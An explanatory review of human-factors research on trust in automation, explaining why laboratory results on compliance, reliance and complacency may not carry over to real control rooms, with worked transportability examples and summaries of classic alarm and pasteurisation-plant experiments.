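# Why laboratory findings on human-machine trust may fail under operational conditions

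## Trust, reliance and the difference between laboratory and field

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in the field have long studied trust in automation, including when people let a machine do part of their job, when they check it, and when they take over from it. Most of this research consists of short experiments. For example, a paid student supervises the automatic controls of a simulated plant for an hour and then leaves. A railway signaller, by contrast, may have worked with the same route-setting software for five years, has learned where it goes wrong, and has to sort out the delays when it does. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed such signallers for *Understanding Is Key* and called it an "open question" whether the laboratory results transfer to real work.

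### What the terms mean

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust, in the sense now commonly used, as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be another person or an automated system, which for Lee and See means any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. A traveller with a flight to catch trusts her phone in this sense when she lets it choose the road to the airport. She can't be sure the road is clear, and she could miss her flight if it isn't. If she had no flight to catch, the question of trust would hardly come up.

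Some definitions of trust leave out vulnerability. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, defines trust as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its tasks. A participant in an experiment can have a lot of that confidence without risking anything.

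People and an automated system that share a task form a human-machine team, such as the traveller and her phone. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that calling machines teammates may mislead users about what they can deliver. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) considers his objection but keeps the word "team" because the members depend on one another and have to coordinate. It adds that the word does not imply that the person and the machine are equals.

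Dependence is what a person does with a system's output, whether that is using, checking, overriding or ignoring it. A traveller who takes the turn her phone suggests depends on the phone, though less so if she looks at the road signs first. Dependence takes two forms, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the system signals a problem, such as getting out of bed when a smoke detector sounds. Reliance is refraining from acting or checking as long as the system gives no signal, such as staying in bed because the detector is silent.

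Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, explain why the distinction is useful. Frequent false alarms should reduce compliance, so that people respond late or not at all (the cry-wolf effect), while frequent missed fires should reduce reliance, so that people keep checking for themselves. However, Lee and See use "reliance" to mean dependence as a whole, so a reader comparing two studies has to check which meaning each one uses.

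Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Someone who relies on tomorrow's weather forecast to plan a picnic, but not on the forecast for ten days ahead, is well calibrated. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See also use the term resolution for how finely trust follows differences in capability. A person who trusts both forecasts to the same moderate degree may be right on average but still have poor resolution.

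Complacency is too little monitoring of a system that usually works, like never opening an automatic backup to check that the files are there. Judging what is "too little" requires a standard for how often a sensible person would check. Automation bias is following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A writer who accepts a spell-checker's wrong correction makes an error of commission. If she leaves "form" where she meant "from" because no red line appeared, she makes an error of omission. Konaev and colleagues use "automation bias" for excessive trust itself, but the term works better as a name for the errors, since a writer in a hurry can make both without trusting her spell-checker much.

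### Why behaviour is a poor guide to trust

Lee and See treat trust as the attitude in a chain that they take from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system (for example, that it was right last week) shape the attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Factors that act later in the chain, such as a heavy workload, lack of time, or the effort of switching the automation on, can change what people do without changing their trust. Confidence in one's own skill also matters.

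People use systems they distrust. Balfe and colleagues review experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants turned to unreliable automation when faults made the plant too difficult to control by hand. A clerk whose employer orders him to run every case through a scoring program will do so even if he distrusts it. The National Academies committee, following Erin Chiou and John Lee, notes that it can be sensible for a person to leave a task to an AI system that does it less well, if that frees attention for something more important.

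The opposite happens too. A driver who trusts her navigation app overrides it on the day she knows the bridge is closed.

Two operators who press the same buttons may trust the machine to quite different degrees. Besides recording behaviour, researchers use questionnaires, and some record brain activity or facial expressions, but Konaev and colleagues report that the measures vary a good deal from study to study. Behaviour remains convenient to measure, and the National Academies committee objects that many studies concerned with system performance treat trust as if it were reliance or compliance. This probably does limited damage in a laboratory, where the experimenter keeps workload, instructions and time the same for everyone, so a difference in behaviour between two groups may well come from a difference in trust. At work all three change at once, so a difference in behaviour may come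 from them instead.

### Laboratory, simulator and field

The settings form a scale, with the laboratory experiment at one end, where the researcher builds the task, assigns participants to versions of it and keeps everything else constant. In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, for example, 32 undergraduates, paid $9 an hour plus bonuses, used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while checking whether the reading on a gauge had left the permitted range. They completed 100 trials of 30 seconds each, 50 minutes in total, and the first 20 were practice.

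One group had no help, and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two had alarms that were wrong on 32 of the 80 trials that counted, with false alarms in one group and misses in the other. The gauge left its range on half of all trials. No working plant could operate with a base rate (how often the event of interest occurs) that high.

Simulated work comes next on the scale. Professionals use their job skills in a simulator, where they face no real danger. For example, pilots fly a simulated flight during which a false engine-fire warning comes on. In the field, people do real work with a deployed system, and their mistakes have real consequences. Researchers there mostly watch, ask questions or go through records, but they can also intervene. For example, they can use an embedded probe, a test case placed unannounced in real work to see how the operator responds.

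A study can resemble field conditions in some respects but not others. For example, a railway signaller with twenty years' experience who spends an afternoon with a new prototype has knowledge of the job that only field experience can teach, but knows the prototype about as well as a student would.

Internal validity is the extent to which a study establishes that one thing caused another. The study by Dixon and colleagues has strong internal validity because its groups differed in little besides the alarm. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, settings, tasks and measures other than those studied. Ecological validity is how closely the task and conditions of a study resemble those of the actual work. Dixon and colleagues concede that their gauge might be considered badly designed in a real application, and they defend it partly by arguing that many real gauges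 are badly designed too.

Ecological validity, the realism of a study's setting and tasks, does not guarantee external validity, the extent to which its results generalize. An experiment in a very realistic cockpit may yield a result that holds only for one airline's crews, and a bare laboratory task may isolate a habit of attention that people have in every setting. *Addressing Challenges of Human AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems* (2025), a set of slides on naval research, lists balancing a realistic scenario with a manageable experiment as its first challenge. According to the slides, unrealistic scenarios are too easy to solve. But every realistic addition, such as a second radio channel or a colleague who interrupts, is also another possible explanation of the result.

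### Four ways a finding can fail

In a hypothetical laboratory study, operators take three seconds longer to respond to an alarm after a run of false ones. This finding can fail to hold in a control room in four ways.

1. The effect shrinks. Operators respond half a second later, which is in the right direction but hardly worth a new alarm system.
2. The effect reverses. Operators respond sooner than before, perhaps because all those false alarms have given them practice in a quick check.
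3. The effect stays but matters less than other influences. The delay is still three seconds, but whether the operator happens to be on the telephone makes a difference of minutes, and a second person on the night shift would do more good than a better alarm.
4. The measure no longer captures the same thing. In the laboratory a slow response meant doubt about the alarm. In the control room the operator believes the alarm and spends the time calling the technician on site, as the rules require.

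Researchers often report an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Suppose false alarms delay responses by three seconds in both the laboratory and the control room. If the standard deviation in the laboratory is three seconds, the reported effect is 1.0, which is large by convention. If it is thirty seconds in the control room, where response times vary far more, the reported effect is 0.1. A reader who sees only these two figures cannot tell whether the delay itself shrank or only became small relative to the variation in response times.

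Balfe and colleagues may have found a real case of an influence that loses its importance outside the laboratory. In laboratory studies, the competence of the automation matters most, but the signallers who intervened little differed from those who intervened a lot mainly in their understanding of the automation.

When a laboratory effect shrinks or reverses in the field, the cause is often a moderator, a condition such as experience or failure rate that changes the size or direction of the effect. Identifying the moderator lets a researcher say where the laboratory result should still hold, which is more useful than saying only that it failed. A field study that finds no effect may also have been too small to detect one. For example, a study of a dozen operators during a busy week might miss a real delay of three seconds.

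### Who has raised the concern, and what depends on it

Human factors researchers have themselves questioned whether laboratory findings on trust apply in the field. Balfe and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that much of this research uses small simulated worlds and college students, and that its results do not necessarily generalise.

Defence analysts reached the same conclusion when considering what armed forces are about to buy. Konaev and colleagues' first recommendation is research under operational conditions, because work on human-machine trust is "predominantly conducted under closely controlled laboratory conditions" and its findings may not hold in complex real ones. They also searched US military research budgets for 2020 and found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 research components on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI, or roughly 2 and 4 per cent. The count is crude, as they partly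 concede, because related work goes by names such as reliability and transparency. In a shorter essay, CSET adds that trust engineers have "built in" for one team may not hold for new members or on a different mission.

The National Academies committee, which worked for a branch of the Air Force Research Laboratory, asks researchers to distinguish coordination in laboratory studies from coordination in settings where goals change and much is uncertain. These settings include complex simulations as well as the field. The committee also considers field studies, including anthropological ones, necessary to find out which situations arise in a given kind of work. The committee and CSET both describe missing evidence, but neither demonstrates that a particular laboratory finding fails, and the committee presents many of its points about trust as its own judgement.

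Alarm designers have to set a threshold, and for a given detector, raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses. Dixon and colleagues ran their experiment to inform that choice, and concluded that false alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did. A designer who applies this finding to a hospital monitor will raise the threshold and accept more misses. If the finding doesn't hold on the ward, those extra misses harm patients without any benefit in return.

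Trainers have to work with conflicting evidence. Konaev and colleagues cite findings that training lowers complacency, because people learn how reliable the system normally is, but also findings that familiarity leads to over-reliance. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show which effect is stronger after two years in the job.

Approval often rests on the assumption that people at work will catch the machine's mistakes, but tests of the machine alone provide little evidence of whether they will. The National Academies committee describes a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Under controlled conditions, the system was about as accurate as human specialists. In clinics in Thailand it proved unusable, for social and environmental reasons that Emma Beede and colleagues discovered only in the field. The problems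 went well beyond trust, but no accuracy test had revealed them. Beede and colleagues noted in 2020 that no rule required developers to evaluate an AI system in real-world conditions, and that it was not customary to do so.

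## Why a laboratory result may or may not carry over

Experiments on automation usually report an average effect, which depends on who took part. In a hypothetical example, an automated aid marks suspicious items on X-ray images at a baggage checkpoint. Novices find 50 per cent of the weapons without the aid and 70 per cent with it, a gain of 20 percentage points. Experts improve from 90 to 94 per cent, a gain of 4 points.

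A researcher who recruits mostly on campus may end up with nine novices for every expert and measure an average gain of 18.4 points. The checkpoint has nine experts for every novice, so its average gain is only 5.6 points. The experiment was sound, and novices and experts each gain as much at the checkpoint as in the laboratory. The averages differ because experience is a moderator of the effect and the two places have different mixes of novices and experts.

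### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when a researcher may carry an effect over from one population to another. In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment for each age group. They want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of a given age respond the same way in both cities, the answer is:

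P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P∗(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is a person's age. The notation do(x) means that an experimenter sets the treatment rather than observing who happens to take it. The star marks New York. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y among Los Angeles residents of age z who receive the treatment, and P∗(z) is the share of New Yorkers who are that age. The sign Σ means the sum of their products over all ages.

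Subtracting the formula's result without the treatment from its result with the treatment gives a version that is easier to remember. The effect in the field is the average of the effects at each level of the moderator, weighted by each level's share in the field. This gives 20 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 5.6 points for the checkpoint, and the same calculation with the experiment's shares gives 20 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 18.4 points.

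If the laboratory study reported the gain for novices and experts separately, anyone who can't run an experiment at the checkpoint needs only a count of novices and experts on the staff to estimate the gain there.

How much re-weighting a result needs also depends on how the researcher expresses the effect. In the example, the aid cuts the novices' misses from 50 in 100 to 30 and the experts' misses from 10 to 6, so both groups miss 40 per cent fewer weapons. A researcher who reports this ratio can apply it to the checkpoint without re-weighting, because experience changes the percentage-point reduction in misses but not the ratio. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) notes that the choice of measure can change which variables count as moderators. The ratio is the more stable measure in this example, but not always, and a manager deciding whether the aid is worth its price needs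 to know how many more weapons the staff will find.

### What the formula assumes

Applying a laboratory result to the field assumes that the effect at each level of a moderator is the same in both places, so that a novice in the laboratory gains as much from the aid as a novice at the checkpoint. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) describes the conditions this requires. Researchers must have measured every moderator on which the study and the field differ, and every level that occurs in the field must also occur in the study. The treatment and the way the outcome is measured must be the same in both, and taking part in a study must not itself change the effect.

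These demands are hard to meet in research on trust, where the "system" may be a mock-up and the outcome a rating on a seven-point scale. Degtiar and Rose add that most of the available methods deal only with differences between people. Researchers who use these methods assume that setting, treatment and outcome pose no further problem. Adjusting a student sample for age and education therefore leaves most of the difference between a student experiment and a control room uncorrected.

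Measuring the wrong moderator can be as bad as measuring none. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the researchers know how well people speak the language but not how old they are. Language skill is correlated with age but does not affect the treatment or the outcome. Suppose New Yorkers have better language skills. If they are older, the researchers need to adjust the Los Angeles result. If they are the same age as Angelenos but learn sooner, the result applies unchanged, and adjusting it would introduce an error. The data on language skill look the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know what caused the difference.

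Years of service may well be a stand-in of this kind. A signaller's response to route-setting software presumably depends on what she has seen it do. In five years she would see about 260 failures if the software fails every week, but only five if it fails once a year. A researcher who matches operators on years of service would therefore be pairing people with very different histories.

The formula must also change when the treatment alters the moderator. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a biological marker through which a drug affects a disease. The shares must then be those that hold once people take the drug, so P∗(z | do(x)) replaces P∗(z).

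This matters for automation because using a system can change the user. Without the aid, the checkpoint with nine experts for every novice finds 86 per cent of weapons (90 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1). The simple formula predicts 91.6 per cent with the aid. Now suppose that after two years of relying on the aid, many of the experts have become worse at spotting weapons, and half the staff perform like novices. The checkpoint then finds 94 × 0.5 + 70 × 0.5 = 82 per cent. The aid still helps people at either level of skill, but the checkpoint's detection rate is 4 percentage points lower than before the aid was installed. Whether people lose skill this quickly is a separate question.

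### When the laboratory has nobody at the field's level

Re-weighting changes how much each participant counts, so it can't represent a group that had no participants in the laboratory. Suppose 80 per cent of the checkpoint's staff have used the aid for years, while everyone in the laboratory used it for an hour and gained 20 points on average. Even if the newer staff at the checkpoint gain the same 20 points, the average gain there is 20 × 0.2 plus 0.8 times the long-time users' gain, which nobody has measured. If the long-time users gain 4 points, the average is 7.2. If they lose 5 points because they have stopped looking at images that the aid leaves unmarked, the average is zero. The laboratory data fit both possibilities equally well, and testing another thousand students would not change that.

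Statisticians call the missing requirement overlap, or positivity. According to Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, neither later adjustment nor more data on the participants can make up for its absence. The resulting error depends on the share of the field the study leaves out and on how much the effect differs between that group and the rest. In the example where long-time users gain 4 points, the error is 0.8 × (20 − 4) = 12.8 points, which is the gap between 20 and 7.2.

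Using Huang's method, a researcher can work out how different the missing group would have to be to overturn the conclusion, and then ask whether that is plausible. At the checkpoint, the aid stops being worthwhile on average if long-time users lose 5 points or more. A supervisor who has watched them for years may be able to judge whether a loss that large is plausible, even though no experiment has measured it.

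Huang's real example is a cash-grant experiment in Northern Uganda. Young adults who received a grant did 337 more hours of vocational training than those who did not. When Huang re-weighted the participants to resemble the rest of the region in characteristics such as age, gender, education and possessions, the estimate fell to 207 hours, and the estimated gain in earnings roughly halved. But everyone in the experiment had applied and passed a screening, so even the least motivated participant had some initiative, while the region also includes people who would never have applied. Re-weighting on a perfect measure of motivation wouldn't have solved this, because nobody in the experiment would have scored low on it.

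Trust experiments also lack real consequences for their participants. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants judged an AI system's comments on code from a real repository, but they did not own the code, and accepting a wrong recommendation had no consequences for them. The paper acknowledges that developers may look more carefully when a real project is at risk. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports a trust experiment whose participants were recruited online and were not actual patients or clients. It found no significant evidence that the effect of performance on trust differed between domains, but cautions that this does not show the effect is universal. Because participants had nothing at stake in any of the domains, the comparison can't show how real stakes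 would change the effect.

Laboratory studies also often don't vary the participants' experience or the system they use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, criticises the field's dependence on lay users and crowd workers. In about a third of the studies it covers, the researchers simulated the AI. A simulated system makes the errors the experimenter wrote for it, which may be nothing like the errors that users of a real system get to know.

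Researchers cannot adjust for "laboratory or workplace" as they would for other variables. Degtiar and Rose rule out adjusting for any variable that fully separates the study from the field. Their example is hospital type, when researchers want to apply a result from teaching hospitals to community clinics.

Sometimes laboratory and field participants differ too much for re-weighting to be credible. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, discuss a bribery study whose participants were Canadian university students in the laboratory and temporary workers in Burkina Faso in the field. Coppock and Green doubt that anyone could convincingly re-weight the students to resemble the workers.

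*Transportability without positivity* (2023) describes two common ways to handle a missing level of a moderator. A researcher can narrow the question to the part of the field that the study covers. For the checkpoint, the claim would then apply only to people in their first hour with the aid, which might be useful to a trainer but wouldn't tell the manager much. Or the researcher can leave the moderator out of the adjustment. This is safe only if the moderator makes little difference, and whether long exposure makes a difference is the question in dispute.

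### The same alarm at two base rates

The base rate is a moderator that experimenters nearly always set far from its value in the field. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, for instance, the gauge left its range on half of all trials. The following example shows the effect by comparing two base rates over 10,000 cases, with an alarm that catches 90 per cent of events and sounds falsely on 5 per cent of non-events.

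| Per 10,000 cases | Base rate 50% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 5,000 | 50 |
| True alarms | 4,500 | 45 |
| False alarms | 250 | about 498 |
| Missed events | 500 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 95% | about 8% |
| Share of silences that are right | about 90% | 99.95% |

The alarm distinguishes events from non-events equally well in both columns. But almost every alarm is true at the high base rate, while about eleven in twelve are false at the low base rate.

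Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, analysed this problem for rear-end collision warnings. Such collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning with a low false alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) makes the same point about rare hazards in general and links it to the cry-wolf effect, citing some air traffic control alerts as an example. Better engineering can only partly solve the problem. For 95 per cent of alarms to be true at a base rate of 0.5 per cent, the alarm in the table would have to sound on only about one non-event in 4,000, instead of one in 20, while still catching 90 per cent of events.

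The differences shown in the table affect what people learn. A participant who works through 100 laboratory cases with a 50 per cent base rate will typically get 45 true alarms, two or three false ones and five misses. An operator who handles 100 cases a day at 0.5 per cent gets about five false alarms a day and a true one roughly every other day. The system misses an event about once every twenty working days. By the end of the first week, the operator has had about 25 false alarms and most likely no misses.

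If false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, the laboratory participant should learn to act on the alarm but keep checking when it is silent. The operator should learn to doubt the alarm and to rely on its silence. Both would be responding sensibly to what they have seen. An operator who responds slowly to an alarm that is true 8 per cent of the time may be better calibrated than one who responds immediately, though this also depends on how much harm a delay would do. A finding about how people respond to "an alarm of this quality" could therefore reverse in the field even if the people were the same.

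Experimenters use high base rates because studying rare failures takes a great many people or a great deal of time. In 80 trials at a base rate of 0.5 per cent, about two-thirds of participants would never see an event. An experimenter can still reproduce the 8 per cent in a short session by making false alarms more frequent, but the alarm then sounds far more often than it would at work, which may annoy participants enough to change the result. Testing several base rates instead reveals a trend, which gives some idea of what to expect at lower rates, although the field rate will usually lie outside the tested range.

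### How often laboratory and field results agree

All this shows that a result can fail to carry over, but not how often. Psychologists have tried to find out by comparing laboratory and field results. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, did this for 38 topics, including aggression, leadership style and memory, using figures from 21 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Each topic had one average effect from the laboratory and one from the field. The correlation between the two was 0.73, where 1 would mean that they line up perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. The researchers concluded that laboratory work had generally produced "psychological truths, rather than trivialities".

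Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. The correlation was almost the same, at 0.71, after he excluded one extreme pair, and 0.64 with that pair included. However, in 30 of the 215 pairs whose signs could be compared (14 per cent), the effect had the opposite sign in the field. The other two pairs included an effect of exactly zero.

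The subfields differed widely. In industrial-organisational psychology, which studies people at work, the correlation was 0.89, and 2 of 71 effects changed sign. In social psychology it was 0.53, and 21 of 80 changed sign. Without the industrial-organisational comparisons, the overall correlation falls to 0.55.

About 23 per cent of small laboratory effects changed sign, compared with 6 per cent of medium effects and 3 per cent of large ones. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since an effect close to zero can be positive in one study and negative in another study of the same thing. Even so, an alarm designed around a small laboratory effect may not work as intended.

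Human factors is closer to industrial-organisational than to social psychology, so the figure of 0.89 looks encouraging. Fradera (2012), in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*, took it as a sign that laboratory work on workplace questions held up fairly well. A later and larger comparison of work-related effects found weaker agreement. Vanhove and Harms (2015), in *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science*, matched 203 pairs of laboratory and field effects and found a rank-order correlation of 0.61. The average effect, also expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field, a drop of nearly half.

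Coppock and Green compared social-science experiments that researchers had run in parallel in the laboratory and the field. They found a rank-order correlation of 0.73 between the laboratory and field results, but warned that researchers put such pairs together ad hoc and report them selectively.

These correlations are weak evidence about trust in machines. A correlation measures whether effects that are large in the laboratory also tend to be large in the field, but not whether the effects are the same size in both. If every field effect were half its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would still be 1. In Mitchell's data, laboratory and field effects differed by only 0.01 on average, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. But the differences for individual topics had a standard deviation of 0.18, while the average effect was 0.17. For any single topic, the discrepancy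 could easily be as large as the effect.

A comparison like Mitchell's can include a topic only if enough people have studied it in both settings for someone to pool the results. Trust in machines is not among the topics for which he gives separate figures, and the shortage of field studies that Konaev and colleagues complain of would make the topic hard to include. Mitchell also uses "field" broadly. He counts comparisons of artificial groups with real ones, and of imagined offences with real ones, neither of which has to involve anyone's job.

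A subfield's average is also not a reliable guide to a topic within it. Even among the workplace topics, Mitchell's correlations range from 0.97 for organisational behaviour to 0.74 for personnel evaluation and job performance. He told the Association for Psychological Science, for *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, that people have to take external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting".

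In Vanhove and Harms, laboratory and field effects were closest in size when the outcome was an attitude. The size of an effect on trust ratings might therefore carry over better than the size of an effect on behavior. This is a guess based on studies of other workplace attitudes, and alarm designers mostly care about behavior.

### What artificial experiments can be used for

*In Defense of External Invalidity* (Mook, 1983) argues that critics of artificial experiments often misunderstand their purpose. Many experimenters aren't trying to predict what people do in the real world. They may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can happen even if it rarely does. On this view, objecting that the participants were students and the task was odd is irrelevant, and may lead people to dismiss good research.

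Some research on trust fits this description. Suppose a theory holds that false alarms affect only compliance and never reliance. If students with a joystick check a silent gauge more often after a run of false alarms, the theory is wrong as a general claim, even though no real gauge behaves like theirs. Similarly, an engineer listing the ways a new control room could go wrong may only need to know that a competent adult can overlook a failure because no alarm sounded. An experiment can show that this is possible, but not how often it would happen in the control room.

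Mook also argues that artificiality can make a finding more convincing. In trust studies, this depends on whether the artificial conditions encourage or discourage checking. If participants know that someone is watching, earn money for every fault they catch, and still stop checking after twenty minutes, it is hard to blame the result on a lack of motivation. If they have nothing to gain or lose, that may be why they stopped checking, and the artificial setting makes the finding less convincing.

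Mitchell agrees that some studies only need to advance a theory. He also points out that Mook himself thought research findings ultimately matter because they help explain everyday life. Mitchell adds that people often draw applied lessons from laboratory results before anyone has tested them elsewhere.

Mook's defence does not cover decisions that depend on how large an effect is or how often something happens. Dixon and colleagues' result is good evidence that false alarms can do more harm than misses, but choosing an alarm threshold for a hospital ward requires knowing how much harm each does at the ward's own base rate. Similarly, a regulator who relies on users to catch most of a system's mistakes needs to know what proportion they catch.

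## What laboratory experiments found and how they were built

The classic experiments on trust in automation lasted hours at most, and in several of them the machine failed every few minutes or more often. Summaries often leave out details like these, but whether a result holds under operational conditions depends on them.

### The pasteurisation plant

Several of the best-known experiments use the same simulated dairy, which Jieun Lee (2020) describes in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater, and a valve sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised, cooler milk is recirculated, and hotter milk burns and is discarded. Participants set the heating by hand, and can either type in a target for the pump or leave the pump on automatic. In some runs the pump or its display malfunctions.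 Afterwards, participants rate how much they trust the pump.

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with this plant. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even a fault that had no effect on overall performance. Muir and Moray also considered responsibility, the expectation that a partner will put others' interests before its own, but competence explained trust better. A simulated pump gives operators little reason to think about responsibility, but an operator in a real plant may wonder whether the supplier discloses known faults.

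Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops distinguishes three grounds for trusting a machine: predictability, or how consistently it behaves; dependability, or how far the operator can count on it as a whole; and faith, or the expectation that it will cope with situations it has not yet met. They expected trust to rest first on predictability and last on faith, as an earlier theory claimed for trust between people, but they found the reverse. The three grounds nevertheless became part of later theory, including that of Lee and See.

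Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with twelve male students in Japan, who earned 2,460 yen for each session of about three hours. Dependability was the best predictor of their trust throughout. FORRT's atlas, a public record of replication attempts, lists the published version of Jieun Lee's study as a failed replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*. Twelve is a small sample, but larger than the original. Jieun Lee had calculated that ten participants would give a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting the original link between faith and early trust. The calculation depends on the original estimate being about right, but significant results from very small samples often overstate the true effect.

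The Japanese students also used the automatic pump more than the original operators did. Jieun Lee attributes this to automation becoming ordinary over the three decades between the studies, although the studies also took place in different countries. In a further experiment, with engineering students, dependability again best predicted trust most of the time, but faith was the best predictor when participants understood how all the subsystems worked. Knowledge of the machine may therefore affect which factor best predicts trust, and people who run a real plant have far more of that knowledge than students can gain in a few sessions.

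Trust does not determine whether an operator runs a pump manually or automatically. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) introduced disturbances that made manual control difficult. Very few operators switched to automatic control, and the others continued manually even when this ended in catastrophic failure. But operators did switch to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible.

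Lee and Moray explain an operator's choice between manual and automatic control by her trust in the automatic controller and her confidence that she can run the plant herself. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in the automation at 6 out of 10. The one who rates her own skill at 8 will tend to keep manual control, while the one who rates his at 4 will tend to hand over. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) tracked both ratings and the operators' choices of control across four experiments.

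Balfe and colleagues review experiments that seem to show the opposite, in which participants turned to unreliable automation when manual control became too hard. Both results can fit a model in which operators compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. A fault makes an operator more likely to use the automation if it lowers her self-confidence, and otherwise doesn't change her choice. This flexibility is also a weakness, because the model can explain either choice after the fact unless researchers measure self-confidence before the operator chooses.

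People seem to divide work with human colleagues in a similar way. *The dynamics of trust* describes two more process-control experiments, which compared automation with human partners in equivalent situations. Trust was associated with task allocation for both kinds of partner, but less strongly when the partner was human.

These findings do not prove that trust causes people to use automation, because an experimenter can assign a participant a faulty pump but not a level of trust. A participant who leaves the pump on automatic may come to trust it because she sees it work.

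### Complacency after twenty minutes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known demonstration of complacency. Forty people worked on a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

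For some participants, the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a low or a high level. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine had changing reliability.

In a second test, monitoring was the only task, and people detected the failures very efficiently regardless of any changes in the routine's reliability. Complacency in this experiment therefore appeared only when steering an aircraft and managing fuel competed for people's attention. This matters for comparisons with real work, where an operator may have long quiet periods on one shift and several tasks at once on the next.

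Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and also gave attention the central role. They report that complacency and automation bias both occur in experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If this is right, the use of students as participants matters less than critics fear.

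However, an effect found in both groups may still differ in size between them. Konaev and colleagues also cite evidence that training lowers complacency, and some of the disagreement may come from what counts as training. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots either short (30-minute) or long (60-minute) training before a flight simulation of the same kind.

### False alarms and misses

The experiment by Dixon and colleagues with the joystick and the hard-to-read gauge tested whether false alarms affect only compliance and misses only reliance. It had four groups of eight students. The false-alarm group's alarm detected all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one. The miss group's alarm never sounded falsely but detected only 8 of the 40 failures. Both alarms were right on 60 per cent of trials. The students learned beforehand which kind of error to expect, and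 after each trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether they had answered correctly.

Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well the students kept the ball in place during the first seconds of each trial, before any alarm or failure. A student who relies on the alarm can give the ball her full attention then. Students with many false alarms did significantly worse than students with a perfect alarm. If false alarms affected only compliance, the two groups should have done equally well, because neither alarm ever missed a failure. The students with false alarms were presumably watching or thinking about the gauge even while the alarm was silent, so false alarms had reduced their reliance too.

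To compare how well the groups detected failures, Dixon and colleagues used d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of how well someone tells events from non-events. Guessing gives a score of zero. The students with no alarm scored 3.03 and those with the perfect alarm scored 3.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those whose alarm missed failures scored 2.61, and those whose alarm gave false alarms scored 2.04.

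The conclusion that false alarms hurt overall performance more than misses therefore rests mainly on the detection results. Joystick error was also higher with false alarms than with misses (243 versus 182), but the difference was not statistically significant. Each group had only seven or eight people (Dixon and colleagues excluded one for unusually poor performance), so only a large difference would have been significant.

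The same data give a rough measure of automation bias. Students in the false-alarm group reported a failure on 35 per cent of trials when their alarm sounded wrongly, but on only 8 per cent when it was rightly silent. The false alarms led them to make many errors of commission, even though they knew the alarm was prone to false alarms. Errors of omission were rarer. Users of the other faulty alarm overlooked only 5 per cent of the failures it missed. But that alarm missed four failures out of five, so nobody could have relied on its silence for long. An alarm that misses one failure in a thousand might produce many more omissions per miss.

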